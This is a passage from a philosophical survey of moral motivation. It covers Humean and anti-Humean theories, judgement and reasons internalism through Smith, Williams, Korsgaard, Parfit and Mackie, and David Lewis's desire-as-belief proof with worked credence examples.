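Many Humeans reply that Ana wanted to do what is right all along. They think her judgement "I ought to warn them" only showed her how to satisfy that desire. Nick Zangwill, for example, says that the motive in such cases is the desire to do the morally preferable thing, or perhaps the right thing. Such a desire would also explain why people's motives usually change when their moral judgements do.

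May objects that this account attributes to Ana a thought she might not have had. Wanting to help her neighbours while believing that it is right is different from wanting to do *whatever is right* and helping them for that reason. He also asks where such a desire would have come from. A Humean can cite her upbringing or some moving experience, but cannot say that she reasoned her way to it, which strikes May as odd for a desire about what one ought to do. This does not seem very odd, though, since most of us came to care about honesty long before we could have defended it. And a desire that is always in the background need not be a conscious thought.

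May has a better answer. Even if Ana reliably comes to want whatever she judges right, she may only be disposed to form that desire when she makes the judgement. She needn't have a further desire to do what is right. May compares this with reasoning about facts. Someone who reasons "if there is poison, the well is closed; there is poison; so the well is closed" is disposed to make such inferences, but needn't have any belief about which forms of inference are valid. Nagel thought that looking for a desire behind every motive was a mistake similar to looking for a belief behind every inference.

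Pigden's account of desire suggests a way to tell whether May's disposition is just the Humean's desire under another name. He thinks that a desire for something disposes us to take any step we believe will bring it about, and to remove obstacles to it. So if Ana wants to do what is right, she will be disposed to find out what is right and to avoid company that makes her callous. If she has only May's disposition, she will want to warn people once she judges that she ought to, but may not care whether she makes such judgements or keeps the disposition. Many conscientious people worry about whether they are right, which favours the Humean in their case. Others help when they see that they should but otherwise don't think about morality, and they look more like the people May describes.

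### Is May's theory more complicated?

May answers Sinhababu's appeal to simplicity by arguing that we should not expect the mind to be simple. Psychologists once spoke of memory, and now distinguish short-term from long-term memory and memory for facts from memory for skills. He also says that he introduces no new kind of motive, because on his theory an ordinary desire moves Ana. He adds only that a belief alone can produce a desire, and Humeans already accept that beliefs lead to desires when an earlier desire is present. Finally, simplicity should decide between two theories only if they explain the facts equally well, and he thinks the Humean explanation of people like Crist is worse.

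The point about memory does not help much, since Humeans also distinguish many kinds of desire. But if May adds only a new way for desires to arise, simplicity is a much weaker argument against him than against someone who believes in besires. He concedes that, on one way of counting, his view still includes an extra process. That seems a minor drawback if there are good examples of the process, so we still need to know whether there are any.

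Other Humeans appeal to the structure of practical reasoning. Simon Blackburn adapts Lewis Carroll's story of a tortoise that accepts the premises of an argument but will not draw the conclusion. Blackburn's tortoise agrees that it would prefer lettuce to souvlaki and that the time has come to choose, but it can still fail to choose the lettuce. Even if it also believes that it is *right* to prefer lettuce, the tortoise might not choose it. Blackburn concludes that something not under the control of fact and reason must always play a part.

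May takes such arguments to assume that only an earlier desire can motivate us. But then we can ask where that desire came from. If it needed another desire before it, we have an infinite regress. If some desires can arise without an earlier one, May sees no principled reason to deny that a belief can produce them. Sinhababu's principle about reasoning does seem to provide one. Hunger arises without an earlier desire, but it is no exception to the principle because it comes from an empty stomach and not from reasoning. However, appealing to the principle here restates the Humean theory without giving an independent argument for it.

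James Lenman tries to supply one. He grants that a moral belief might simply cause a desire, but says this would be as unintelligible as wanting parsley on the moon. He thinks reasoning gives us a new desire only when that desire serves one we already have. May replies that "it's right", unlike "there is no parsley there", shows what the agent saw in the action. He also notes Korsgaard's suspicion that people who doubt reason can motivate already assume it can only find means to our ends. Friedrich (2013), in *Belief and Motivation*, agrees that the dispute depends on whether a belief can make motivation rational. He argues that it can, because rationality requires us to be motivated to do what we believe we have most reason to do. May and Friedrich seem right that we find Crist intelligible and the person who wants parsley on the moon baffling, but an explanation can make sense of an action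 and still leave out part of what caused it.

### When the belief stays and the motive goes

Suppose Ana has been severely depressed for months. She hears about the poison and judges, as clearly as ever, that she ought to warn the village, but she feels no motivation to do it. If her judgement could motivate her by itself, why doesn't it now? Humeans explain this by saying that her judgement never could, and that depression has taken away the desire that used to motivate her.

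This is a serious objection to anyone who holds that a moral belief motivates people whatever state they are in. It is especially awkward for McDowell, who says that people who fail to act have a clouded view of the situation. In his examples, a contrary desire clouds the view, but Ana has none. He could say that depression clouds it too, and perhaps it sometimes does, since the world may look unimportant to a depressed person. But if Ana describes the danger accurately and insists that nothing else matters as much, we would need some reason to think her view is clouded other than the fact that she doesn't get up.

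May can answer this objection more easily because he claims only that moral beliefs *sometimes* produce desires. A belief that fails to produce a desire in someone who is ill can still produce one in a healthy person without help from a prior desire.

In *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, Swartzer denies that severe depression supports the Humean at all. He argues that the objection works against any important form of judgement internalism only if it relies on some general constraint on motivational states. If the constraint were, for example, that a motivating state must motivate people whenever they are in it, desires would probably fail it too. Ana may also long to see her sister, cry when the visit falls through, and yet be unable to answer the letter inviting her. If we say that she still wants to see her sister, desires can also fail to move people, and the same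 failure hardly counts against beliefs. If we say that she can't really want to because she does nothing about it, we make it true by definition that whatever depression removes is a desire.

The details of a case might still favour one explanation over the other. If Ana no longer cares whether she does right or wrong, she may have lost a standing desire to do right. If she sits in her chair tormented by guilt about the neighbours, she seems to have kept that desire, but the illness has stopped it from motivating her. Real patients are better evidence on this point than imaginary ones, because philosophers choose the symptoms of the patients they imagine.

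## Whether obligation and motive must go together

Many judgement internalists would now say that Ana can sincerely judge that she ought to warn the village even if she is too depressed to feel any motivation to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they commonly make exceptions for conditions such as depression and weakness of will, and they don't claim that the motive must outweigh all others. Judgement externalists think that even a healthy person with a strong will could make the judgement and not be moved.

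Reasons internalism is about having a reason, not about judging what one ought to do. Judgement internalism implies nothing about a callous villager who never asks himself what he ought to do, since he has made no judgement. Reasons internalism implies that he has no reason to warn anyone if no amount of sound deliberation would make him care.

In *Making Moral Judgements*, Millar (2005) traces much of the confusion in this debate to the word "judgement", which can mean either the act of judging or what someone judges. Ana's act of judging may be hasty or ill-timed, while what she judges is true or false. Even if nobody could perform the act without feeling some motivation, it could still be true that a person who feels none ought to warn the village.

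### Three claims that seem inconsistent

Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates the three claims that gave his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) its title. Applied to Ana, they are:

1. Her judgement that it is right to warn the village expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. If she judges that it is right to warn the village, then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
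3. She is motivated to do something only if she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and the two are distinct states.

Each claim is plausible on its own. But claims 1 and 2 imply that a certain belief necessarily brings motivation, and by claim 3 it must then also bring a desire. If beliefs and desires are distinct, it should always be possible to have the belief without the desire.

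Non-cognitivists such as Hare give up claim 1, externalists such as Philippa Foot and David Brink give up claim 2, and anti-Humeans such as Nagel and McDowell give up claim 3. Smith thinks the triad also explains why people hold these theories. In his view, traditional non-cognitivists deny that moral judgements are beliefs because they accept claims 2 and 3. This seems wrong about Ayer, Smith's example, since Mahon found that Ayer declined to endorse claim 2.

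In *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, Strandberg (2024) rejects one easy way to make the claims consistent, which is to suggest that we might call a belief a moral judgement only if a desire accompanies it. The belief and the desire could then be distinct but necessarily connected, just as a widow must have had a husband, though they are distinct people, because we wouldn't otherwise call her a widow. Once we make exceptions for irrational people, however, claim 2 becomes the claim that moral judgements motivate people if they are rational. Strandberg thinks that only something in the content of the judgements could explain this, and a rule about which beliefs we call moral judgements doesn't concern their content.

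### Pigden's objections to the argument for non-cognitivism

Anyone who accepts claims 2 and 3 can argue from them that claim 1 is false. Pigden points out in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?* that both premises must be stronger than they look. Claim 2 must mean that moral judgements motivate people without any earlier desire. Claim 3 must rule out both beliefs that create new desires and beliefs that motivate people without any desire. Otherwise a moral judgement could be an ordinary belief that produces a desire, which then leads to the action.

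Pigden finds no good argument for the stronger version of claim 2. Hume pointed to the pains people take to teach morals. But governments also take pains to print on cigarette packets that smoking kills, and this information influences smokers only because they don't want to die. Parents who teach their children right from wrong usually teach them to want to do right as well.

Pigden offers counterexamples to the stronger version of claim 3. In one, he is watching *The Simpsons* when a friend mentions that there is beer in the fridge. A Humean will say that the news can interest him only if he already wants beer. Pigden replies that he may have had no such desire, only a disposition to acquire one when he hears that there is cold beer nearby. Similarly, someone who likes chocolate need not have a standing aim of eating it, but tends to want some when they see or smell it.

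Even geometry can create desires. At forty, Thomas Hobbes saw a copy of Euclid open at Pythagoras's theorem and exclaimed that the theorem was impossible. He followed the proof back through earlier demonstrations until he was convinced, and fell in love with geometry. He later wanted to square the circle and to build a deductive science of politics. Pigden says Hobbes did not want these things as a means to something he had wanted before.

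Pigden takes another example from Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume. Most of us want our lives to go well in the long run. Nobody can want this before they think of themselves as a being who lasts through time and can enjoy things or suffer, so we are not born with the desire. Nor do we usually want it for the sake of something else. Reid concluded that we acquire the desire when we acquire the beliefs. The example is less decisive than Pigden suggests, because a desire may require certain beliefs without being produced by them. Perhaps it simply develops as children grow up, once they have the necessary concepts.

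A Humean could also say that Hobbes had a dormant desire for certainty, just as Sinhababu says Roberta had a dormant desire that others not suffer. And Pigden admits that Hobbes's beliefs did not motivate him entirely by themselves, since most people who open Euclid don't fall in love with geometry. So Pigden's examples are consistent with a modest version of the motivation reading, on which a belief moves only people who are disposed to respond to it. They are a stronger objection to the argument for non-cognitivism, which assumes that moral judgements can motivate in a way no ordinary belief can. If news about beer can create a desire in someone with the right disposition, then perhaps a belief about right and wrong can too.

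Eggers identifies another problem. Non-cognitivism is usually a thesis about our moral concepts and language, so to support it, claim 3 must mean that beliefs *could not* motivate by themselves, not just that they don't as a matter of psychological fact. Sinhababu defends only the psychological claim, and only for human beings, so even if he is right, non-cognitivists can't use his theory as their premise. However, Eggers thinks they can rely on a weaker claim than claim 2. They need only say that moral judgements can motivate people, which many of their opponents accept, not that they necessarily do.

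### Can all three claims be true?

Smith himself rejects non-cognitivism. He thinks the three claims are consistent, and that they appear inconsistent only until we understand what moral judgements are about.

On Smith's analysis, if it is right for Ana to warn the village, she has a normative reason to do so. She has a normative reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, which means having all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith adds that all fully rational people would agree on what they wanted done in her situation. Her judgement that it is right to warn the village is therefore a belief about what everyone would want if fully rational, and such a belief can be true or false, as claim 1 requires.

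Suppose that Ana has this belief but no desire to warn anyone. She lacks a desire that she believes she would have if her desires were coherent. Smith regards this as a kind of incoherence, and rational people tend to remove it by acquiring the missing desire. He therefore restates claim 2 as the claim that if she judges it right to warn the village, she is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Claim 3 is also preserved, because the desire that moves her is distinct from her belief.

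Copp (1995), in *Moral Obligation and Moral Motivation*, objects that if we call people irrational merely *because* their moral judgements don't motivate them, the restated claim is a tautology. He thinks a weak-willed person may be rational in every respect. Smith can reply that the incoherence he describes is an independent reason for calling such people irrational.

In *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, Suikkanen questions whether this is incoherent, arguing that Smith never explains what coherence between a belief and a desire would be. Two beliefs conflict if they cannot both be true, and two desires conflict if we cannot satisfy both. Ana's belief that her fully rational self would want her to go can be true even if she satisfies her desire to stay at home, so the two are compatible in this sense.

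This test seems too lenient. Suppose a villager believes that the water is clean and also that all his evidence shows it is poisoned. Both beliefs could be true, since evidence can mislead, but something is clearly wrong with holding them together. Ana's combination of attitudes may be faulty in a similar way. This comparison makes Smith's claim more plausible but does not explain it, and Suikkanen is right that we would like an explanation.

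The agreement among fully rational people is also open to question. Smith accepts that his analysis describes our moral concepts and does not prove that anything fits them. If fully rational people would not agree, nobody has reasons of the kind he describes, and our moral judgements rest on a mistake. In 2024 Smith wrote that the route he took to this theory in the book leads to a dead end. He now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent.

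### The amoralist

Brink argued that internalists can't take the amoralist's challenge seriously enough. The amoralist asks, "I agree that it's right, but why should I care?" Internalists must reply that nobody who fully understands the question could ask it, unless they are ill or irrational.

According to internalists, someone who seems to be an amoralist is either insincere or uses moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call right. Some people do talk like this. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge that he knows what he did was "wrong". But a retired magistrate who has lost all interest in morality might still be able to work out, better than her neighbours, what people ought to do in situations that nobody has considered before. She would not be repeating what others call right, because they have not yet said anything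 about these situations. An internalist could answer that she is predicting what they would say, but it is hard to see why we should prefer this description, except to save internalism.

Internalists can point out that it sounds very odd to say, "It's right for me to do it, but I'm not motivated to." Sander, in *A Frege-Geach Style Objection to Cognitivist Judgment Internalism*, compares this with "It's raining, but I don't believe it," which is also odd but isn't a contradiction, since it can rain without my believing it. When we say it is raining, we lead our hearers to assume we believe it. Similarly, someone who says "I ought to" leads us to assume some motivation, and can cancel the assumption by adding, for example, that they are too depressed to do anything.

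Sander also argues directly against building a motive into the meaning of moral statements. Suppose someone reasons as follows: it is right for me to fight in this war; if it is right for me to fight in this war, it is right for me to kill people; so it is right for me to kill people. A pacifist can accept the "if" statement without any inclination to fight. So if a motive were part of the meaning of "it is right for me to fight", those words would mean different things in the two premises, and a valid argument would rest on an ambiguity.

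The objection does not work against internalists who make no claim about meaning. Millar tries to avoid this kind of difficulty by tying motivation to the *act* of making a moral judgement, in which we hold ourselves and others to account. But he concedes that it is logically possible to have a moral belief without being motivated, which is almost all an externalist needs.

### Caring about rightness as such

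Smith's main argument for judgement internalism concerns people who change their minds about a moral question. Suppose Jones, who has been joining protests outside an abortion clinic, comes to believe that abortion is permissible. We would expect her to stop going, at least if she is good and strong-willed. Internalists can say that this change in motivation comes from the nature of moral judgement, but externalists have to explain it some other way.

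Smith thinks externalists, who deny that moral judgment and motivation must go together, have to say that a good person wants to do *what is right, whatever it turns out to be*. On this view, Jones protested because she thought it was right, and she stops when she no longer thinks so. Smith objects that good people care directly about justice, their friends and their children. Someone who cared about their children only because it was right to do so would have a "fetish or moral vice". In a well-known phrase, a husband has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife because husbands ought to save their wives.

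May criticises Humeans for assuming, without good reason, that everyone has a desire to do what is right. Smith objects that such a desire would be a bad one to act on.

Pigden, an externalist, replies that Smith should instead be explaining why people in general tend to follow their moral judgements. Nazis and inquisitors also did what they thought they ought to do, and many of them were highly conscientious, so the explanation need not make people look admirable. If the desire to do right is left over from early childhood, that may be embarrassing, but it is no reason to think we don't have it.

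He also denies that externalists must portray good people as caring only about rightness. He joined Amnesty International because he wanted a good cause to support, but after some years he cared about political prisoners for their own sake. If he changed his moral views, his concern for them might take a while to change. This seems true to life, and it counts against Smith, whose argument assumes that a good person's motives reliably change as soon as their judgements do.

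Sometimes we need the additional thought that an act is right in order to do it. Pigden imagines that Amnesty asks him on two successive nights to write a letter for a prisoner. One is a Peruvian philosopher whose politics he admires, and he writes eagerly. The other belongs to a violent sect that despises everything Pigden believes in, and he would happily leave the man in prison. He reflects that even this man has rights and writes the letter because it is the right thing to do, and it would be strange to call this motive a vice.

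Other externalists explain Jones's change without making rightness her main concern. Copp suggests, much as May later did, that a good person may simply be disposed to want whatever they judge right, with no further desire behind it. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks the desire to be moral helps turn the judgement into a new desire, but the person need not be thinking of the desire to be moral when they act. Smith has shown at most that good people have concerns besides doing what is right, and externalists can agree.

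### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Does he have a reason to join?

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), distinguishes two interpretations of the claim that Owen Wingrave has a reason to join the army. On the internal interpretation, the claim is false if nothing in Owen's "subjective motivational set" would lead him to join after sound deliberation. On the external interpretation, it can be true whatever his motives are. Owen's family mean it in the external sense, since they would not withdraw it if they learned that he had no motive to join.

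On the internal interpretation, a person's motivational set includes loyalties, emotional reactions, projects and dispositions to value things, as well as desires in the ordinary sense, and none of these need be selfish. Deliberation involves more than finding means to ends. Owen might work out how to fit two aims into one life, or decide what would count as an entertaining evening. He might also imagine an outcome so vividly that he gains a new desire or loses an old one. But not every desire gives a person a reason to act. A man who wants gin and has been handed petrol mistakenly thinks he has a reason to drink it.

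Williams argues against external reasons as follows. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join *for that reason*, and the reason would then help to explain what he did. The truth of the family's claim could not explain this alone, because the claim was supposed to be true even while he had no motive. Something psychological must be added, most obviously that Owen comes to believe that family honour is a reason for him to join. Williams grants that this belief would probably motivate him. But once Owen has the belief, he has a suitable motive, so the internal interpretation is true of him too.

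So Williams asks how Owen could come to believe it. His family might win him over with moving speeches, but that would not show that they were right. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to acquire the motive because he sees the matter correctly. Williams takes this to mean that if Owen deliberated rationally, he would come to be motivated *whatever motives he started with*. But then there is no motive for the deliberation to start from. Williams sees no reason to think that deliberation could ever produce a motive in this way, and infers that external claims are probably all false, unless they are incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

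Williams still allows us to criticise people, as when he calls the man who mistreats his wife cruel. But he thinks we cannot add that they are irrational, and he calls the suggestion that they are "bluff".

Williams also declines to discuss "ought", because he finds it unclear how reasons relate to what we ought to do. His argument therefore has consequences for obligation only if we add that people always have a reason to do what they are obliged to do. Many philosophers accept this assumption, but nothing in the story of Owen Wingrave supports it.

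### Korsgaard's reply

Christine Korsgaard answered Williams in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She agrees that reasons must be able to motivate us, but only in the sense that they "must be capable of motivating rational persons" (quoted in Paul Russell, *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*). Because people are not always rational, a consideration can still be a reason for someone even if it doesn't motivate them.

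People can fail to be moved even by the reasons that Humeans accept. Someone may want to be rid of a toothache, know that a dentist could see them this afternoon, and still do nothing because of grief, rage or illness. Korsgaard calls this "true irrationality". We wouldn't say that the person had no reason to see the dentist.

She then asks what a motivational set contains. Williams assumes that Owen couldn't reason from anything in his set to a motive unconnected with those he already has. But perhaps every rational being's set includes a capacity to be moved by principles of pure reason, meaning principles that hold whatever we happen to want. If there are such principles, everybody has a motive from which deliberation can start. To exclude this, Williams would have to show that pure reason yields no principles about what to do, which his argument about motivation doesn't show. Korsgaard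 concludes that doubts about whether reason can motivate have force only if we already doubt that there are such principles.

Russell thinks this is too quick. Korsgaard compares being moved by a reason with being convinced by a proof, where we don't look for a special mechanism to explain why someone who follows a sound proof believes its conclusion. But a belief is a view of how things are, whereas an action changes the world, and Russell wants to know how reason alone brings that change about. Saying that rational people must be moved by reasons isn't enough, since that only defines rationality. He points out that Kant himself regarded how reason alone can produce action as a fundamental problem.

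The lack of an explanation does not show that Williams is right, though it is reasonable to want one. Williams accepts that imagination can create new desires, but he doesn't explain how either. Korsgaard has shown that his argument is incomplete, but not that any principles of the kind she needs exist.

Her reply also shows how little reasons internalism implies on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on internal and external reasons lists several accounts of when a reason must be able to motivate someone. Williams's condition is that the person deliberates faultlessly from their existing motives, Korsgaard's is that they are practically rational, and McDowell's is that they are ideally virtuous. On McDowell's version, even the most callous villager has a reason to warn the others, because the danger would move him if he were virtuous.

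### Obligations that could never move the person who has them

Suppose that no amount of rational deliberation would lead the poisoner to care about the villagers. Almost everyone would say that he is still obliged to tell them what he has done. But if Williams is right, he has no reason to tell them.

There are two main ways to maintain that the poisoner is obliged to confess. Externalists such as Brink think it is contingent whether people have a motive, or even a reason, to do what morality requires. On their view, the poisoner is obliged to confess whether or not he has any reason to care about that obligation. Parfit holds instead that the poisoner has a very strong reason to confess, because a claim about reasons is not a claim about what would motivate anybody.

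Parfit's view challenges a crucial step in Williams's argument, the assumption that an external claim implies that rational deliberation would motivate Owen. Williams remarks that Owen's family almost certainly don't mean this. He presents this as a difficulty for his opponents, who would have to show that the family use the words in a different sense from everyone else. But Parfit can say that the family use "reason" in its ordinary sense and are wrong about military honour. If they don't mean that deliberation would motivate Owen, this is some evidence that Parfit understands the ordinary sense better than Williams does.

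Copp uses a point of Jonathan Dancy's against internalism in general. Dancy wrote that we can't escape the practical relevance of moral considerations by saying that we don't care about them. Copp adds that we also can't escape it by saying that they don't *motivate* us. If the poisoner tells the villagers that their deaths don't move him at all, they will not conclude that he was free to poison them.

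A man who could never be moved to confess is still able to confess, since he can speak and knows where the villagers live. So the objection that nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do does not apply to him. If his lack of concern counted as an inability, we would have to excuse people who are completely callous and blame only those who are partly callous.

### Mackie's objective values

J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values would have to be like Plato's Forms. Plato trusted his philosopher-kings with unlimited power because, as Mackie reads him, anyone who knows the Form of the Good is driven to pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. Such knowledge would provide "both a direction and an overriding motive". A good thing would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". Mackie thought that such properties would be utterly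 unlike anything else in the world, and that none exist. Since he also thought that people claim they exist when making ordinary moral judgements, he concluded that these claims are all false.

If knowing our duties overcame every other motive, the poisoner would run to close the well as soon as he recognised that he ought to, however much he hated the village. That would indeed be very strange, but it is not clear why it must be so for it to be true that he ought to close the well. Philosophers since Mackie have uniformly rejected the idea that knowledge of our duties would overcome every other motive, and most no longer attribute any motivating power to moral properties. Korsgaard is a partial exception. She thinks that people and other animals can tell us what to do and make us do it.

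Smith finds two different ideas in Mackie. One is that anyone who recognised an objective value would be motivated by it, which seems to require that the Humean theory of motivation is false. The other, which Mackie shares with Kant, is that moral requirements give people reasons regardless of what they want. Mackie treated these as the same idea, but they lead to different arguments.

The power to attract people doesn't by itself create an obligation. Even if everyone found a smell irresistible, nobody would be obliged to follow it. The motivating force of moral judgements also doesn't seem to come from moral properties. An inquisitor may feel as strongly drawn to burn heretics as Ana does to warn her neighbours, but burning heretics isn't right, so its rightness can't be what moves him. If a false moral belief can move him, we don't need a special property to explain why a true one moves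 Ana.

If Mackie's argument doesn't rely on the power to attract, he has to show that there are no reasons independent of what people want. On Smith's interpretation, Mackie would say that no argument could lead every rational agent to acquire the relevant desire. This is a serious objection to Smith and Korsgaard, who think that reasons depend on what would move rational people. It doesn't affect the views of Parfit, who denies that they do, or Brink, who can accept that some people have obligations but no reason to fulfil them.

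Mackie could still find it strange that a fact can count in favour of an act regardless of anyone's desires. But facts seem to count in favour of *beliefs* in this way. If a laboratory finds poison in a village's water, that is a reason to believe the water is dangerous, even for a villager who would rather not know.

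## Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good: David Lewis's proof

Even if some facts count in favour of an act regardless of what anyone wants, people who believe those facts might still not be motivated to do it. One way to rule this out is to say that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. David Lewis, who sided with Hume about motivation, tried to refute this idea mathematically in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996).

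Lewis begins with an example in which your department must hire either Neiss, a friendly and sensible person you have known for years, or Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean will say that your belief moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that we have "cold" desires, like the wish to hire the best candidate, as well as "warm" ones, like the wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and that cold desires move us too.

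Lewis counts any state that moves people as a desire, so opponents who think that beliefs can move people must say that some desires are beliefs, or at least that the two necessarily go together. He gives them an exact version of this claim, the desire-as-belief thesis: a rational person wants something precisely as much as they are confident that it would be good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2015) notes that everyday weakness of will already shows that ordinary people violate the thesis, so Lewis's proof is about whether a perfectly rational person could satisfy it.

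### Credence, value and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). If Ana thinks rain tomorrow is as likely as not, her credence in rain is 1/2. A conditional credence is a credence in one thing, supposing that another is true. Ana's conditional credence in rain given clouds, written P(rain given clouds), is the share of the cloudy possibilities in which it also rains.

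Lewis takes his measure of desire from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. To find how much Ana values something, we average the values of the ways it might turn out, weighting each by its probability given that the thing happens. Suppose she is thinking of selling honey at the market. She thinks that if she goes, there is a 3/4 chance of a sunny day, worth 1 to her, and a 1/4 chance of a wet one, worth 0.2. The value of going is then 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

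Ana revises her credences by Bayesian updating. When she learns something, she rules out every possibility in which it is false. She then scales up her credences in the remaining possibilities, keeping their proportions, until they add up to 1 again.

### The contradiction

Suppose that after the poisoning the village council considers digging a new well. Let A be the statement that it will dig, and G the statement that it would be good if it did. Ana is unsure about both. If we measure value from 0 to 1, the thesis says that V(A), the value she gives to A, equals P(G), her credence in G. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, sets out Lewis's simpler proof, from the 1996 paper, which runs as follows:

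1. V(A) = P(G), before and after Ana learns anything.
2. Learning A does not change V(A), because the weights in the average already assumed that A was true.
3. Learning A changes her credence in G from P(G) to P(G given A).
4. By line 1, V(A) must equal her credence in G both before and after she learns A. Since V(A) has not changed, P(G given A) = P(G).

So learning that the council will dig must not change Ana's confidence that digging would be good. Piller (2000), in *Doing What Is Best*, sums this up as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness. That claim is false. Suppose John comes to parties only when he is in a good mood, and parties go well when he is. His arrival is then evidence that his arrival is good.

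A defender of the thesis might restrict it to cases in which A and G are independent, but new evidence can make them dependent. Suppose Ana's credences in A and G are both 1/2 and she considers them independent. The council's clerk, who knows the truth about both, then tells her only that at least one is true.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| The council digs, and digging is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
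| The council digs, and digging is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not dig, though digging would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not dig, and digging would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Digging is good in the first and third rows, so P(G) rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But the two rows in which the council digs are still equally probable, so P(G given A) stays at 1/2. The thesis now requires Ana to want the well to degree 2/3, and together with line 2 it also requires her to want it to degree 1/2.

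Requiring only an approximate match between desire and credence doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap can be large and can go in either direction. If Ana had begun with a credence of 1/100 that the council would dig, the clerk's remark would have raised P(G) to about 0.99 and left P(G given A) at 1/2.

The 1988 paper reached the same conclusion by a longer route, which Lewis later called "needlessly complicated". It showed that if the thesis were true, no evidence could change both how likely someone thinks A is and how much they want A. In his counterexample, Frederic learns that Stanley has been lying to some pirates about being an orphan. Frederic now thinks the pirates are more likely to be angry with Stanley. He also thinks Stanley deserves their anger, so he wants it more than he did before. Lewis concluded that we must give up either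 the thesis or Bayesian updating, and that we should give up the thesis.

### Does the proof show too much?

The proof does not depend on what "good" means. We could replace G with "digging would best satisfy my desires" and derive the same contradiction. But Humeans can hardly deny that rational people want whatever they believe would best satisfy their desires. Piller therefore thinks something must be wrong with the argument, since it implies that nobody could deliberate correctly, conclude that an option is best and want it for that reason. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Humeans can accept the thesis as a requirement of rationality, because such a requirement would not make desires and beliefs the same state.

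The proof also threatens some non-cognitivists. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, notes that people who think calling something good *expresses* a desire for it also want the judgement and the desire to match. So even if the proof is sound, it doesn't favour Hume's side as clearly as Lewis hoped.

### Wanting something on the supposition that it happens

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, suggested replacing P(G) in the thesis with P(G given A). In his example, a man who cares only about money is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha. He thinks her death next year would be good only if he would then inherit a fortune, which he would unless there was a recession. But Agatha would hate to die in a recession and would try to hang on. Suppose that a recession is as likely as not, and that she has a 10 per cent chance of dying if there is one and a 30 per cent chance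 if there isn't. His credence that her death would be good is 1/2. But if she does die, the probability that there is no recession is 3/4, so he should value her death at 3/4. On Price's view, we should assess an outcome on the supposition that it is actual.

This blocks Lewis's proof. In the table, P(G given A) is 1/2 before and after the clerk speaks, so Ana's desire can stay at 1/2. Piller objects that people who think everything that happens is for the best would have to value both A and its opposite at 1. But that result seems right, since such people should be content whatever happens.

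According to Campbell, Lewis replied that Price's version amounts to saying that we should value A to the degree that we expect something objectively good to happen if A is true. All rational people would then ultimately want the same thing. Lewis regarded this as a form of anti-Humeanism, but "not the right form". He was attacking the view that beliefs fix a person's desires but that two rational people with the same evidence could still want different things. Campbell answers that Price's formula also allows for such differences, as long as each person may have their own standard of what is good. But many anti-Humeans would not need this answer. Nagel, for one, thinks the reasons he describes apply to everybody, and Lewis did not try to refute the version on which they do.

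Campbell also argues that the table begs the question. He uses the thesis to derive that P(G) is really a conditional credence, namely Ana's credence that things will go well given that the council digs. If so, P(G) cannot differ from P(G given A) in the way the table shows. As Campbell acknowledges, however, Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition could have a credence that always matches a conditional credence. That result is controversial, but if it is correct, Campbell has shown only that the thesis fails for a different reason.

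### If "good" changes its meaning

The table assumes that G remains the same statement when Ana's credences change. Hájek and Pettit call this a loophole. If "it would be good if the council dug" means "I approve of its digging", what Ana says depends on her own state of mind, which the clerk's news may change. After the news, "good" could pick out a different set of possibilities, whose total credence again equals her desire.

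Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. For almost any degree of desire, we can find *some* statement that the person believes to the same degree, but the match doesn't make it the statement that the thing is objectively good. The reply also makes disagreement hard to explain, because if Ana says that digging would be good and a neighbour says it would not, each has only described their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume they are alike can treat such a difference as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

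Hájek and Pettit are more convincing about the word "right". Many philosophers think that the right act is the one with the best expected results, given what the agent believes. On that view, what is right for Ana changes whenever her credences do, so the proof does not apply to her belief that an act is right. But this helps only some anti-Humeans. Hájek and Pettit suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on desire, and they allow that Lewis's result may support him on that point.

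### Does learning A leave its value unchanged?

Bradley and Stefánsson reject line 2 of the proof. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a statement usually measures how much you would welcome the news that it is true. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, you will not be very excited to learn it. Once you are certain of something, it is no longer news, and its value becomes neutral. They find a similar idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that we desire only what we do not already have.

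This shows that line 2 is false of news value, but perhaps not of every kind of desire. Parents who learn that their child has survived an operation stop hoping for the child's survival, but they don't care about it any less. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that such changes in value come from the way Jeffrey sets the zero point of his scale, and that the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse can stay the same. Lewis could therefore use a scale on which the values of complete possibilities stay fixed, which would make line 2 true. According to the abstract of *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce both accept a thesis that implies line 2.

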